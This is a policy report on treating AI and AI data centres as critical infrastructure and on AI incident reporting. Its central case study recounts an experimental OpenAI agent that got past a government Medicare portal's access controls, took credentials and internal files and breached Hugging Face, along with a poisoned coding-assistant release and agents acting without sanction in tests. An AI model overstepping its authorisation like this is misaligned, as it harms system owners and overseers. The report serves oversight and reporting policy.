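A shared flaw could do more damage than an outage. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers had installed 964,000 times. Amazon distributed the altered version through an official marketplace, and the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The incident supports the case made by Americans for Responsible Innovation better than the group's usage figures do, because the attack could have harmed many organisations at once before any of them noticed.

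The evidence on data centres is stronger. On 20 October 2025 a software fault in Amazon's cluster of data centres in northern Virginia disrupted online services worldwide for much of a day, including those of British banks. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

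AI probably meets CISA's criterion, but that is a low bar because it requires only that disruption *could* be debilitating. Much like the agencies that assessed AI in their sectors in 2024, neither organisation estimates how likely a serious failure is or how long it would have to last before people were in danger.

### What would a new sector add?

President Biden added no sectors when he renewed the list in 2024, even though CISA had suggested space and the bioeconomy, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024). Officials said that space was already part of too many sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unusual enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI avoids both problems because no existing regulator covers its risks adequately and some of its dangers are specific to it, such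 as poisoned training data and the theft of a model's weights.

The comparison with space weakens this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation says AI needs its own sector partly because it runs through finance, energy and government, which is close to the reason officials gave for refusing one to space. Some of the unusual dangers also have little to do with keeping services running. If a Chinese company copied an American model, the United States would lose a commercial and perhaps a military advantage, but an American hospital using that model would be unaffected. The better argument is that no single sector's lead agency is responsible for a flaw in a shared model that affects banks, hospitals and utilities on the same day.

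A lead agency might help when an intrusion affects several companies. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, they took 17,600 actions over about four and a half days and used exposed credentials to access accounts on four other services, according to SC Media. An agency with good contacts at all the companies could have warned the four services during the intrusion, if someone had noticed it and told the agency.

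But CISA may be able to do this without a new sector. In July the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI to replace the confidential forum it closed in 2025. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* described four kinds of council, including cross-sector ones for emerging threats. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at the department, told CyberScoop that CISA's director can also use the programme to add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore put OpenAI and Anthropic in the information technology sector. A separate sector would mainly add an agency that Congress could hold responsible if the response was not coordinated.

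### The narrower proposal

The American Security Project's proposal avoids many of these difficulties by leaving out models and chips. It would make AI data centres the 17th sector, with CISA in charge. Data centres now fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and the physical security and staff vetting rules that protect federal systems do not extend to most private ones.

The proposal also addresses the two-way dependencies between sectors that the Carnegie paper described. The utilities that supply data centres are often poorly defended, and data centres can in turn endanger the utilities. An attacker who switched computing work on and off could change one site's electricity demand by more than 100 megawatts, and data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids. The American Security Project wants CISA to lead a permanent group with the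 agencies for water, energy and communications, which would map these dependencies and run joint exercises. The group would be useful even if the president never created the sector.

The American Security Project would focus the sector on the largest sites by using the definition in a 2025 executive order on permits, which covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. This threshold is the proposal's weak point, because power demand is easy to measure but a poor guide to a site's importance. A 300-megawatt site that only trains new models could burn down without interrupting any service, although the developer would lose months of work. A 20-megawatt site that runs software for emergency call centres would fall outside the sector. The threshold would need to take account of who relies on the site.

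It is unclear whether making AI a US critical-infrastructure sector would have helped the data centres that Iran attacked, which were in other countries. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines the US government's obligations to privately owned American data centres abroad.

### Objections

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, thinks AI is the wrong thing to designate. He describes it as a product of critical infrastructure and says the systems it relies on, such as data centres and communications, are "probably critical", according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He prefers protecting the most important systems instead of broad sectors, which would suit data centres, since some matter far more than others, but would be harder to apply to models, whose importance depends on customers CISA may not know about.

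Hayden expects agencies to fight over who oversees AI, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken leading roles in AI policy. He recalled how hard it was to agree on which agency should be responsible for space. He thinks the government will one day treat frontier models as critical infrastructure, possibly through the existing information technology sector. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, also expects companies such as OpenAI to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, but warns that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

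CISA may also lack the staff and money to take on a new sector. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and that the president's budget for 2027 proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more posts. At the hearing where Visner spoke, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cited CISA's own finding that 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. The agency has begun to rebuild. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported that it planned to hire 329 people in what it called mission-critical roles, and that the homeland security secretary said it needed about 600. The American Security Project acknowledges the problem and asks for more money and staff along with designation. Without them, CISA would have to help another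 set of companies with a smaller staff.

Some supporters fear that designation would introduce regulation indirectly. SC Media's commentary warns against using it as a "regulatory hammer" that slows the use of AI. Designation alone would not do that, since most of the system is voluntary. But the American Security Project wants it to lead to minimum security standards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable ones, so companies that dislike the idea are right to expect more than voluntary meetings.

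Designation could also protect today's leading companies from competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that the lead agency coordinate financing and faster permits, and identify "systemically important" AI companies for priority help. A small developer would struggle to compete with a rival with this status, and investors might assume that the government would rescue the rival in a crisis. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, saying that the country had at least five major developers and others would replace one that failed. That is a fair answer to a bankruptcy, which gives customers some time to move, but a poor one to a sudden outage, because a hospital cannot test and install a new model in an afternoon.

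### Washington at the end of 2026

The Trump administration has adopted neither proposal. The critical-infrastructure list still had 16 sectors in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division*. The American Security Project suggested that Trump amend or replace Biden's paused memorandum on infrastructure, but he has not done so. CISA's place in AI policy is uncertain too. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the task force had left CISA out, and that experts thought this could hamper the agency's work with infrastructure operators.

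The American Security Project pointed to H.R. 5927, a bill in Congress that would extend emergency industrial powers to selected AI infrastructure projects. Those powers could speed up construction, but extending them would not give data centres a lead agency. Members of Congress have put more effort into electricity legislation. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to make data centres pay for the power infrastructure they need, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

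Two data-centre proposals from members of Congress address security mostly in passing, and neither would tell an operator whom to contact during an attack. Representative Suhas Subramanyam's four bills would have officials weigh national security, along with effects on communities and the environment, before anyone builds a data centre, according to News India Times' *Virginia Congressman Suhas Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan* (2026). Representative Greg Landsman plans a single large bill covering data centres' power costs, water, land and secrecy agreements once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, according to Saxena's *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (2026).

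### What Britain and the EU have done

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, the first addition to its list since 2015. The designation covers data centres whether or not they run AI, so officials do not have to work out which ones belong to the AI industry. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a team of senior officials to monitor threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and help coordinating the emergency services during an incident.

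Designation brought data centre operators more government attention and support but imposed no security duties. Those duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the Bill requires most data centres with a capacity of one megawatt or more to manage their security risks and report significant incidents within 24 hours. The threshold is ten megawatts for companies that run a data centre only for themselves. Both thresholds are far below the American Security Project's 100 megawatts and would cover many ordinary sites whose failure would hurt only a few customers.

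The EU's NIS2 Directive lists cloud and data-centre providers among its sectors of high criticality, so larger providers have legal security duties without a separate designation. Financial regulators have gone further for the suppliers most important to banks and insurers, naming 19 technology companies for direct EU oversight in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This resembles Andersen's idea of concentrating on the most important systems, except that the European regulators can inspect the companies.

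Neither approach treats a model developer as infrastructure in its own right. If a developer released a faulty update and hundreds of hospitals lost the tool that sorts their urgent scans, the data centres would still be working and their operators would have nothing to report. Britain's bill could cover this case because it lets regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. A regulator could in principle designate a model developer, but it would first have to know how many hospitals used the same model.

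## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics system

Even if Britain designated a model developer as a critical supplier, it would still depend on the company to report what its models do. Australia depended on OpenAI in this way in June 2026, when an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. No Australian official noticed. OpenAI reported the breach 12 weeks later, in an email to a public inbox, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. The breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

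### What the agent retrieved

OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model by giving it research questions of the kind users might ask. One was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer, so it got around the portal's restrictions and reached files that were not public. OpenAI had not authorised this and never intended to release the model, which did not have all the safeguards of its public products.

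OpenAI said the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model also wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records, and Albanese said nothing suggested a wider compromise of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

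OpenAI's models had also been active on the websites of three other public bodies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said these contacts appeared to be "entirely normal" and to involve only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But four days later, OpenAI said its models had obtained configuration details and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and survey statistics from Victoria's health department that may not have been meant for the public. It said they had also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

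### Who knew, and when

Prime Minister Albanese gave the government's account in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). He dated the breach to 18 June, though it was already early on 19 June in Canberra when it happened. On 23 November the government also tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) turned them into a timeline.

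| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal at around 4–5 a.m. |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models breached Hugging Face, then starts reviewing earlier training and tests |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the portal breach internally |
| Early September | Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
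| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, about 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and reports it to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber and signals intelligence agency |
| About 18 September | Services Australia tells its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
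| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 days to report it. The government announced it 14 days later.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explanation is weaker because the company's email to Services Australia was wrong. The email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but 18 days later the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The error could have given the agency less reason to change its passwords and keys.

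OpenAI's email also correctly described the problem as a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server, but the more urgent news was that OpenAI's model had already used it. The inbox was for members of the public to report weaknesses, so staff handled the message as a tip. They started validating it on Monday 14 September, after a weekend, and confirmed it the next day. The response would probably have been faster if OpenAI had telephoned the ASD in August and said that its model had broken into a government server.

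OpenAI had at least one opportunity to tell a minister in person. Marles met Altman about a week before the email, when OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for roughly three weeks. It is unclear whether Altman knew.

The Australian government was also slow, though by days rather than weeks. The prime minister's office learned of the breach four days after the agency confirmed the flaw. The tabled messages show that by then staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

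### Did Washington know first?

There is no public evidence that any US agency knew about the breach before Australia did or passed on a warning. A warning from American intelligence would naturally go to the ASD, which heard about the breach from Services Australia on 15 September. This suggests, but does not prove, that no ally had told the ASD earlier. Albanese said details that touched on national security would stay confidential, and these would include a warning between intelligence agencies.

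OpenAI had no obvious duty to tell American officials either. The voluntary US testing scheme set up in June covers models that developers are about to release, and this model was not one of them. On the day of the breach, Washington was blocking all foreigners, Australians included, from Anthropic's newest models on security grounds. It had given much more thought to which foreigners could use American models than to what those models might do to computers in other countries.

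### How Hugging Face found out

CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models* reports that Hugging Face itself detected an AI agent in its systems, contained it and reported the breach. OpenAI then revealed that the agent came from its own test of models' hacking abilities. Sibenco dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July and notes that the ASD later drew attention to the incident. The ASD therefore warned Australians about this breach before anyone had discovered another OpenAI breach in an Australian government system.

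OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age. If Hugging Face had been less alert, OpenAI might not have looked, and Services Australia might still not know about the breach.

Governments also have to trust companies that report finding no breaches. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Anthropic has some credibility here because it disclosed its own models' break-ins in July, but other developers may not have searched at all.

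### The 18 recommendations

Albanese announced a rapid review on the same day as the breach. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes it as a review of "Australian Government arrangements", so it mainly concerned the government rather than OpenAI. The department ran the review with five other bodies, including the ASD and Services Australia, so the agency that had missed the breach helped review how the government handled it.

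On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. The government published them without the review's findings or the report itself, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. One question in September was why government systems failed to detect the agent. Other public bodies with old portals could use the answer, but the government has not released it.

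Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model doing things its developer did not intend) and of cyber incidents involving agents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately. The policy is probably heading that way, but the government has accepted only a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the text gives no start date. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of the year, would set out a proper way to notify the government. Legislation should follow in 2027. Until then, disclosure is voluntary, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends'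 *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, which adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law.

The effect of a reporting deadline will depend on when it starts to run. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found. To shorten that period, the law would have to require developers to monitor their models while they run. OpenAI says it now does this, with alarms for unauthorised internet activity, and that it has added controls to block live internet access.

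Faster reports are possible. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further breach on 2 October, apparently the one that OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about within 48 hours. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing on 6 October that the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. Some early reports will turn out to be wrong, as the one that took 29 days did.

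Officials will also have to decide how much misaligned behaviour is worth reporting. The agent's attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare failed, and if every developer reported every such attempt, the government might receive more reports than anyone could read. But the agent went on to the Medicare portal straight afterwards, so a report of the failed attempts could have been the first warning.

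### Changing the criminal law

The Medicare breach broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Marles had been less sure in September, when he said it "definitely" raised the question of whether a law had been broken. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government was the obvious party to report one, and it had promised urgent advice on whether the breach was illegal.

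The review recommended that the Attorney-General's Department, Home Affairs and the federal police examine criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulation and a separate offence of "failure to prevent". That offence could apply when a model does something harmful and its developer has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the model to break in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said people should not be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

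Much would depend on what counts as reasonable. OpenAI ran a model with live internet access and without its full safeguards, and it restricted that access only after the breaches were discovered. A prosecutor might argue that it should have restricted access in June. OpenAI could reply that it had no reason to expect a model looking up medicine spending to attack a government server. The offence may also require harm, and there was very little in this case.

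Criminal liability could work against the reporting duty. If a company's lawyers think a report could be used in a prosecution, they will want to spend longer checking the facts. The government seems to have recognised this, because according to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. The protection would have to be generous enough to encourage prompt reporting, without letting careless developers escape prosecution just because they reported.

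### A regulator and the government's own defences

The government also plans an AI safety regulator that can fine companies and evaluate models independently. *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, UA.News' summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists six obligations the government is considering for developers. They would have to report incidents, keep safety controls in place throughout a model's life, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent assessments and respond when the rules change. The assessments will be the hardest to secure, because Australia would be asking for the same access to American models that Britain nearly lost in September.

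Several recommendations address the government's own weaknesses, calling for AI training for staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Gallagher had already asked for the old portal's data to move to a better-protected government site. Burke said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now need about ten hours. At that speed, attackers could exploit a flaw before staff who check an inbox once a day read a warning about it.

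The recommendation most relevant to risk assessment, which has attracted little attention, is that agencies responsible for national crisis plans must consider how AI could affect each hazard in those plans and report by the end of 2026. Britain asks departments to do something similar when it updates its risk register.

### An incident that fitted no category

At the press conference on 24 September, a journalist asked Albanese whether a state or somebody else was behind the agent. The usual responses to a cyber incident, such as sanctions or arrests, require an adversary. In this case, OpenAI had identified itself as the agent's owner, apologised and offered to help. Officials instead needed a way to make the company explain how the model had behaved and prove that it had stopped.

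The small amount of harm also made the case hard to classify. Albanese described the privacy consequences as minor and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Both descriptions were fair, and the breach would hardly register on Britain's impact scale. But the harm was small because the portal held only statistics, and nobody had designed the test to ensure that. The case is best understood as a near miss, an event that could have caused more harm than it did, and few national assessments have a category for near misses.

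The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* noted that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney. This gave Australia some leverage, and OpenAI's executives had good commercial reasons to appear before parliament and apologise. A developer with no customers or investments in Australia could ignore an Australian reporting deadline, and Canberra would have to ask that developer's own government for help. Australia has not published any arrangement with Washington for such requests.

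## What governments would need to measure and report

OpenAI decided when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and how much to disclose. European officials were just as dependent on a developer when they rehearsed a larger crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

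### What officials lacked in a rehearsed crisis

In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so moving against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. But the government could at least pressure the company. It lost that leverage in the second turn, when a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download.

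The officials had no agreed point at which a wave of AI-assisted attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. National agencies had no baseline assessment of the exposure of infrastructure and government systems, so they could not decide what to protect first. The officials also could not test the model's risks themselves. They had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, and the developer had reasons to play the risks down.

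Some of this difficulty came from RAND's scenario, which gave the government a stake in the company, and at most 60 people took part. The missing baseline is harder to attribute to the scenario, because it matches the American audit, in which none of the 17 sector assessments included a level of risk.

A government can fairly easily write a crisis threshold, such as ten hospitals turning away emergency patients for 24 hours. But a minister can only use that threshold if somebody is counting the hospitals and checking whether the attacks on them have a common cause. To judge AI risks more generally, governments need to measure exposure, capability, events and losses.

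### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of essential work that depends on AI. It is useful to measure how many people would lose a service if the AI stopped, and how many hours the operator could keep going without it. Suppose 12 of a country's 40 water companies schedule their pumps with the same AI service, and those 12 supply 3 million people. If five of them, supplying 2 million, have staff who can still schedule the pumps by hand, a three-day outage would threaten the water supply of the other 1 million. A list of AI uses, like the ones American agencies compiled in 2024, would only show that 12 companies use the service.

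Sector regulators could collect these figures because they already supervise the operators. The main obstacle is that operators may not know the figures themselves. Gérôme Billois of the consultancy Wavestone, quoted in Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), says most of the large companies his firm advises barely monitor how they use AI. A vendor may also have added a model to software that the operator bought years ago. Regulators could also ask vendors, and could have operators switch off an AI tool for a day to see which work stops. The finished map would help an attacker choose targets, so governments should publish sector totals and keep the names secret.

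### Capability

Testers can measure a model's capability in hours, by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the model reliably completes alone. A second Paris Peace Forum (2026) paper reports that for cyber tasks this length was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimate of eight months made a few months earlier. At the faster pace, it grows almost sixfold in a year and more than thirtyfold in two years, the period over which Britain scores malicious risks. A capability finding therefore needs a date and should probably have an expiry date.

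Government testing institutes are the obvious bodies to collect this information, but they depend on developers for access to the strongest closed models. California is trying to reduce that dependence. In September 2026 its governor signed two laws that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. This matters because the model that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one. But these summaries are still the developers' own accounts, which officials in RAND's exercises had no way to check.

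Capability tests also cannot show what attackers are doing. The Paris Peace Forum argues that governments and companies have spent three years focusing on pre-release tests and have neglected to record real misuse. It assumes attackers use AI and asks how much AI adds to an attack and with what effect.

### Events

Governments are closer to counting incidents and near misses than to measuring exposure, but the counts are easy to misread. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases from public sources, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. If the use of AI doubled over the same period, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. If the increase came from more press coverage, the figures are weak evidence of any change in the number or rate of incidents.

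Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident counts cannot measure risk without knowing how much people use the systems and what share of incidents they report. Self-driving cars are a rare case where both are available. California requires companies testing them to report collisions and has records of the miles driven, so anyone can calculate collisions per mile. By contrast, the researchers found only 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over more than ten years, with an average delay of 170 days before a report appeared. For AI in infrastructure, a comparable measure would be failures per operator-year (one operator using a tool for one year). For agents, it might be unauthorised intrusions per million hours of work.

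With that unit, even a record without failures is informative. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event never happens in *n* trials, one can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*. If 500 water companies each ran an AI chlorine control for a year without a failure, the yearly chance of failure would probably be below 0.6%. The hypothetical water company choosing between staff training and a chlorine backup needed to know whether that chance was above 0.4%. About 750 operator-years without a failure would be enough to justify buying the training.

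This calculation works only if every company reports its failures and the tools are similar. A major model update may mean restarting the count. But many operators together can build up 750 operator-years quickly.

AI-assisted attacks are hard to measure because nobody sees the whole event. The Paris Peace Forum explains that model developers see what people ask their models to do but rarely whether an attack succeeds. Network security firms see the attack's traffic, and makers of security software for individual computers see which programs ran, but neither can usually tell whether AI was involved. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can see almost none of the model's use. There is also no agreed standard for labeling a cyber incident as AI-related.

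The Forum distinguishes attacks in which a person directs every step, those in which a person sets the goal and checks in occasionally, and those with nobody in the loop. An incident form could ask which of these applied and what the AI did that the attacker could not otherwise have done. Asking only whether the attacker used AI would not help much, since most attackers may soon use it for something.

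Near misses should go on the same form, because they can reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt. In July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people 19 times in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

### Losses

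Loss figures should cover money, deaths and injuries, and time without a service. Customer-hours are a convenient unit for lost service. A blackout that affects 200,000 customers for nine hours amounts to 1.8 million customer-hours, the same as one that affects 20,000 customers for 90 hours. The longer blackout may be much more dangerous for people who need medical equipment, so officials should record the duration as well as the total.

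Regulators already receive much of this information after major failures, and insurers have data on costs. It is harder to determine how much of a loss AI caused. The Paris Peace Forum cites an average cost of about $4.4 million for a data breach in 2025, but that average includes breaches that didn't involve AI. If a country's breaches rose from 100 to 130 in a year, the extra 30 would cost about $132 million at that average. Officials could attribute that sum to AI only if they had good reason to think the other causes had stayed the same.

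Near misses need a separate estimate of potential harm, because their actual losses are small by definition. In the Medicare case, officials could record that the agent obtained only statistics and internal files, and then estimate what would have happened if the same portal had held medical records. They should keep the two figures apart so that a few alarming hypothetical cases don't outweigh actual losses.

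### Who has to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 has since come into force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will take effect at the start of 2027. These laws require the company that builds the model to report, whereas older cybersecurity laws put that duty on the operator whose systems are attacked or fail.

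| Law and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Death, injury or signs of greatly increased catastrophic risk from a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows such a risk | No duty; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
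| New York RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | New York State | Essentially the same as in California | No duty |
| US cyber-reporting law for infrastructure (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, detailed rules pending in June 2026 | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Not covered | No duty |
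| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations, in force since 2018 | Significant effect on an essential service | 72 hours | Sector regulator | Not covered | Allowed but not required |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025 | Wider, including some incidents that could do serious harm | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | Regulator and NCSC | Partly covered | Allowed but not required |
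| EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk, in force | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code | EU AI Office | No binding duty | No duty outside the EU |
| EU NIS2 Directive, in force, though not yet written into law everywhere | Significant incident at an essential or important organisation | Early warning in 24 hours | National cyber authority | Voluntary | Other affected EU countries |

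Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition as New York's law, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

What counts as a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 counts a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the AI break-ins so far has clearly met this standard.

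California's officials also said that the best-known case, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through voluntary disclosures, victims, independent researchers and government testers.

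Even when an incident meets the threshold, the company must report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. It need not estimate the losses or say how much it had been using the model, so officials could not calculate an incident rate from a year of reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while AI is changing too quickly for settled rules. But it also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

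No US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and that all 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. A member of Congress has proposed a duty to report attempts to evade human oversight. In September OpenAI asked Congress for national rules that include incident reporting.

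### The Medicare breach under each law

None of these laws would clearly have required anyone to report the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded internally by 12 August. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The deadlines in the last column run from those dates and assume each law applied.

| Law | Would it have required a report? | Report due if it had |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, because there was no death, injury or catastrophic risk | OpenAI to California by 27 August |
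| RAISE Act | No, for the same reason, and it was not in force | OpenAI to New York by 15 August |
| CIRCIA | No, because it covers American infrastructure | Services Australia to CISA by 18 September |
| UK regulations of 2018 | No, because the portal was not British and no essential service failed | Services Australia to a regulator by 18 September |
| UK Bill | No, because the portal was not British | First notice from Services Australia by 16 September |
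| EU AI Act | Unclear, probably not | OpenAI to the AI Office by 17 August under the code |
| NIS2 | No, because the portal was outside the EU | Early warning from Services Australia by 16 September |

The EU AI Act is the least clear case. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. They also report that OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, and that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could also have argued that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, since it never meant to release the model involved.

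The developer laws would have led to a report between 14 and 26 days before OpenAI's email of 10 September. The operator laws would not have led to a report before the email, because Services Australia learned of the breach from it. A similar break-in at a British hospital or a Danish power company could also go unreported under operator laws if the operator did not notice it. Operator laws still matter, because a developer cannot see how its model's actions affected a hospital's services.

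The report also might not reach the victim's government. OpenAI would have reported to authorities in California, New York or the European Union, none of which would have had to tell the Australian government. *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. The simplest rule would require the developer to notify the victim and the victim's national cyber agency at the same time as its own regulator. Neither California nor New York law requires this.

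Australia plans its own reporting law but has not set the deadline for companies to report, according to HeadTopics. The law should also name a telephone number or monitored address for urgent reports from foreign companies.

### The OECD form and the G7 questionnaire

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in February 2025, could help governments collect comparable information, though it does not oblige companies to report incidents. Its 29 criteria, a few of them mandatory in each report, cover matters such as the date, the kind and severity of harm, the sector affected and what the AI system was doing. Countries can use the same form while keeping their own laws on who must fill it in.

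The OECD also separates incidents, in which AI leads to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Officials would have to record the Medicare breach as one or the other. If they decided that obtaining the internal files harmed nobody, they could still record a hazard, which none of the laws in the table clearly requires. A form with a field for what the AI system did would also have put the most urgent fact, that OpenAI's model had already used the flaw, near the top of the company's message.

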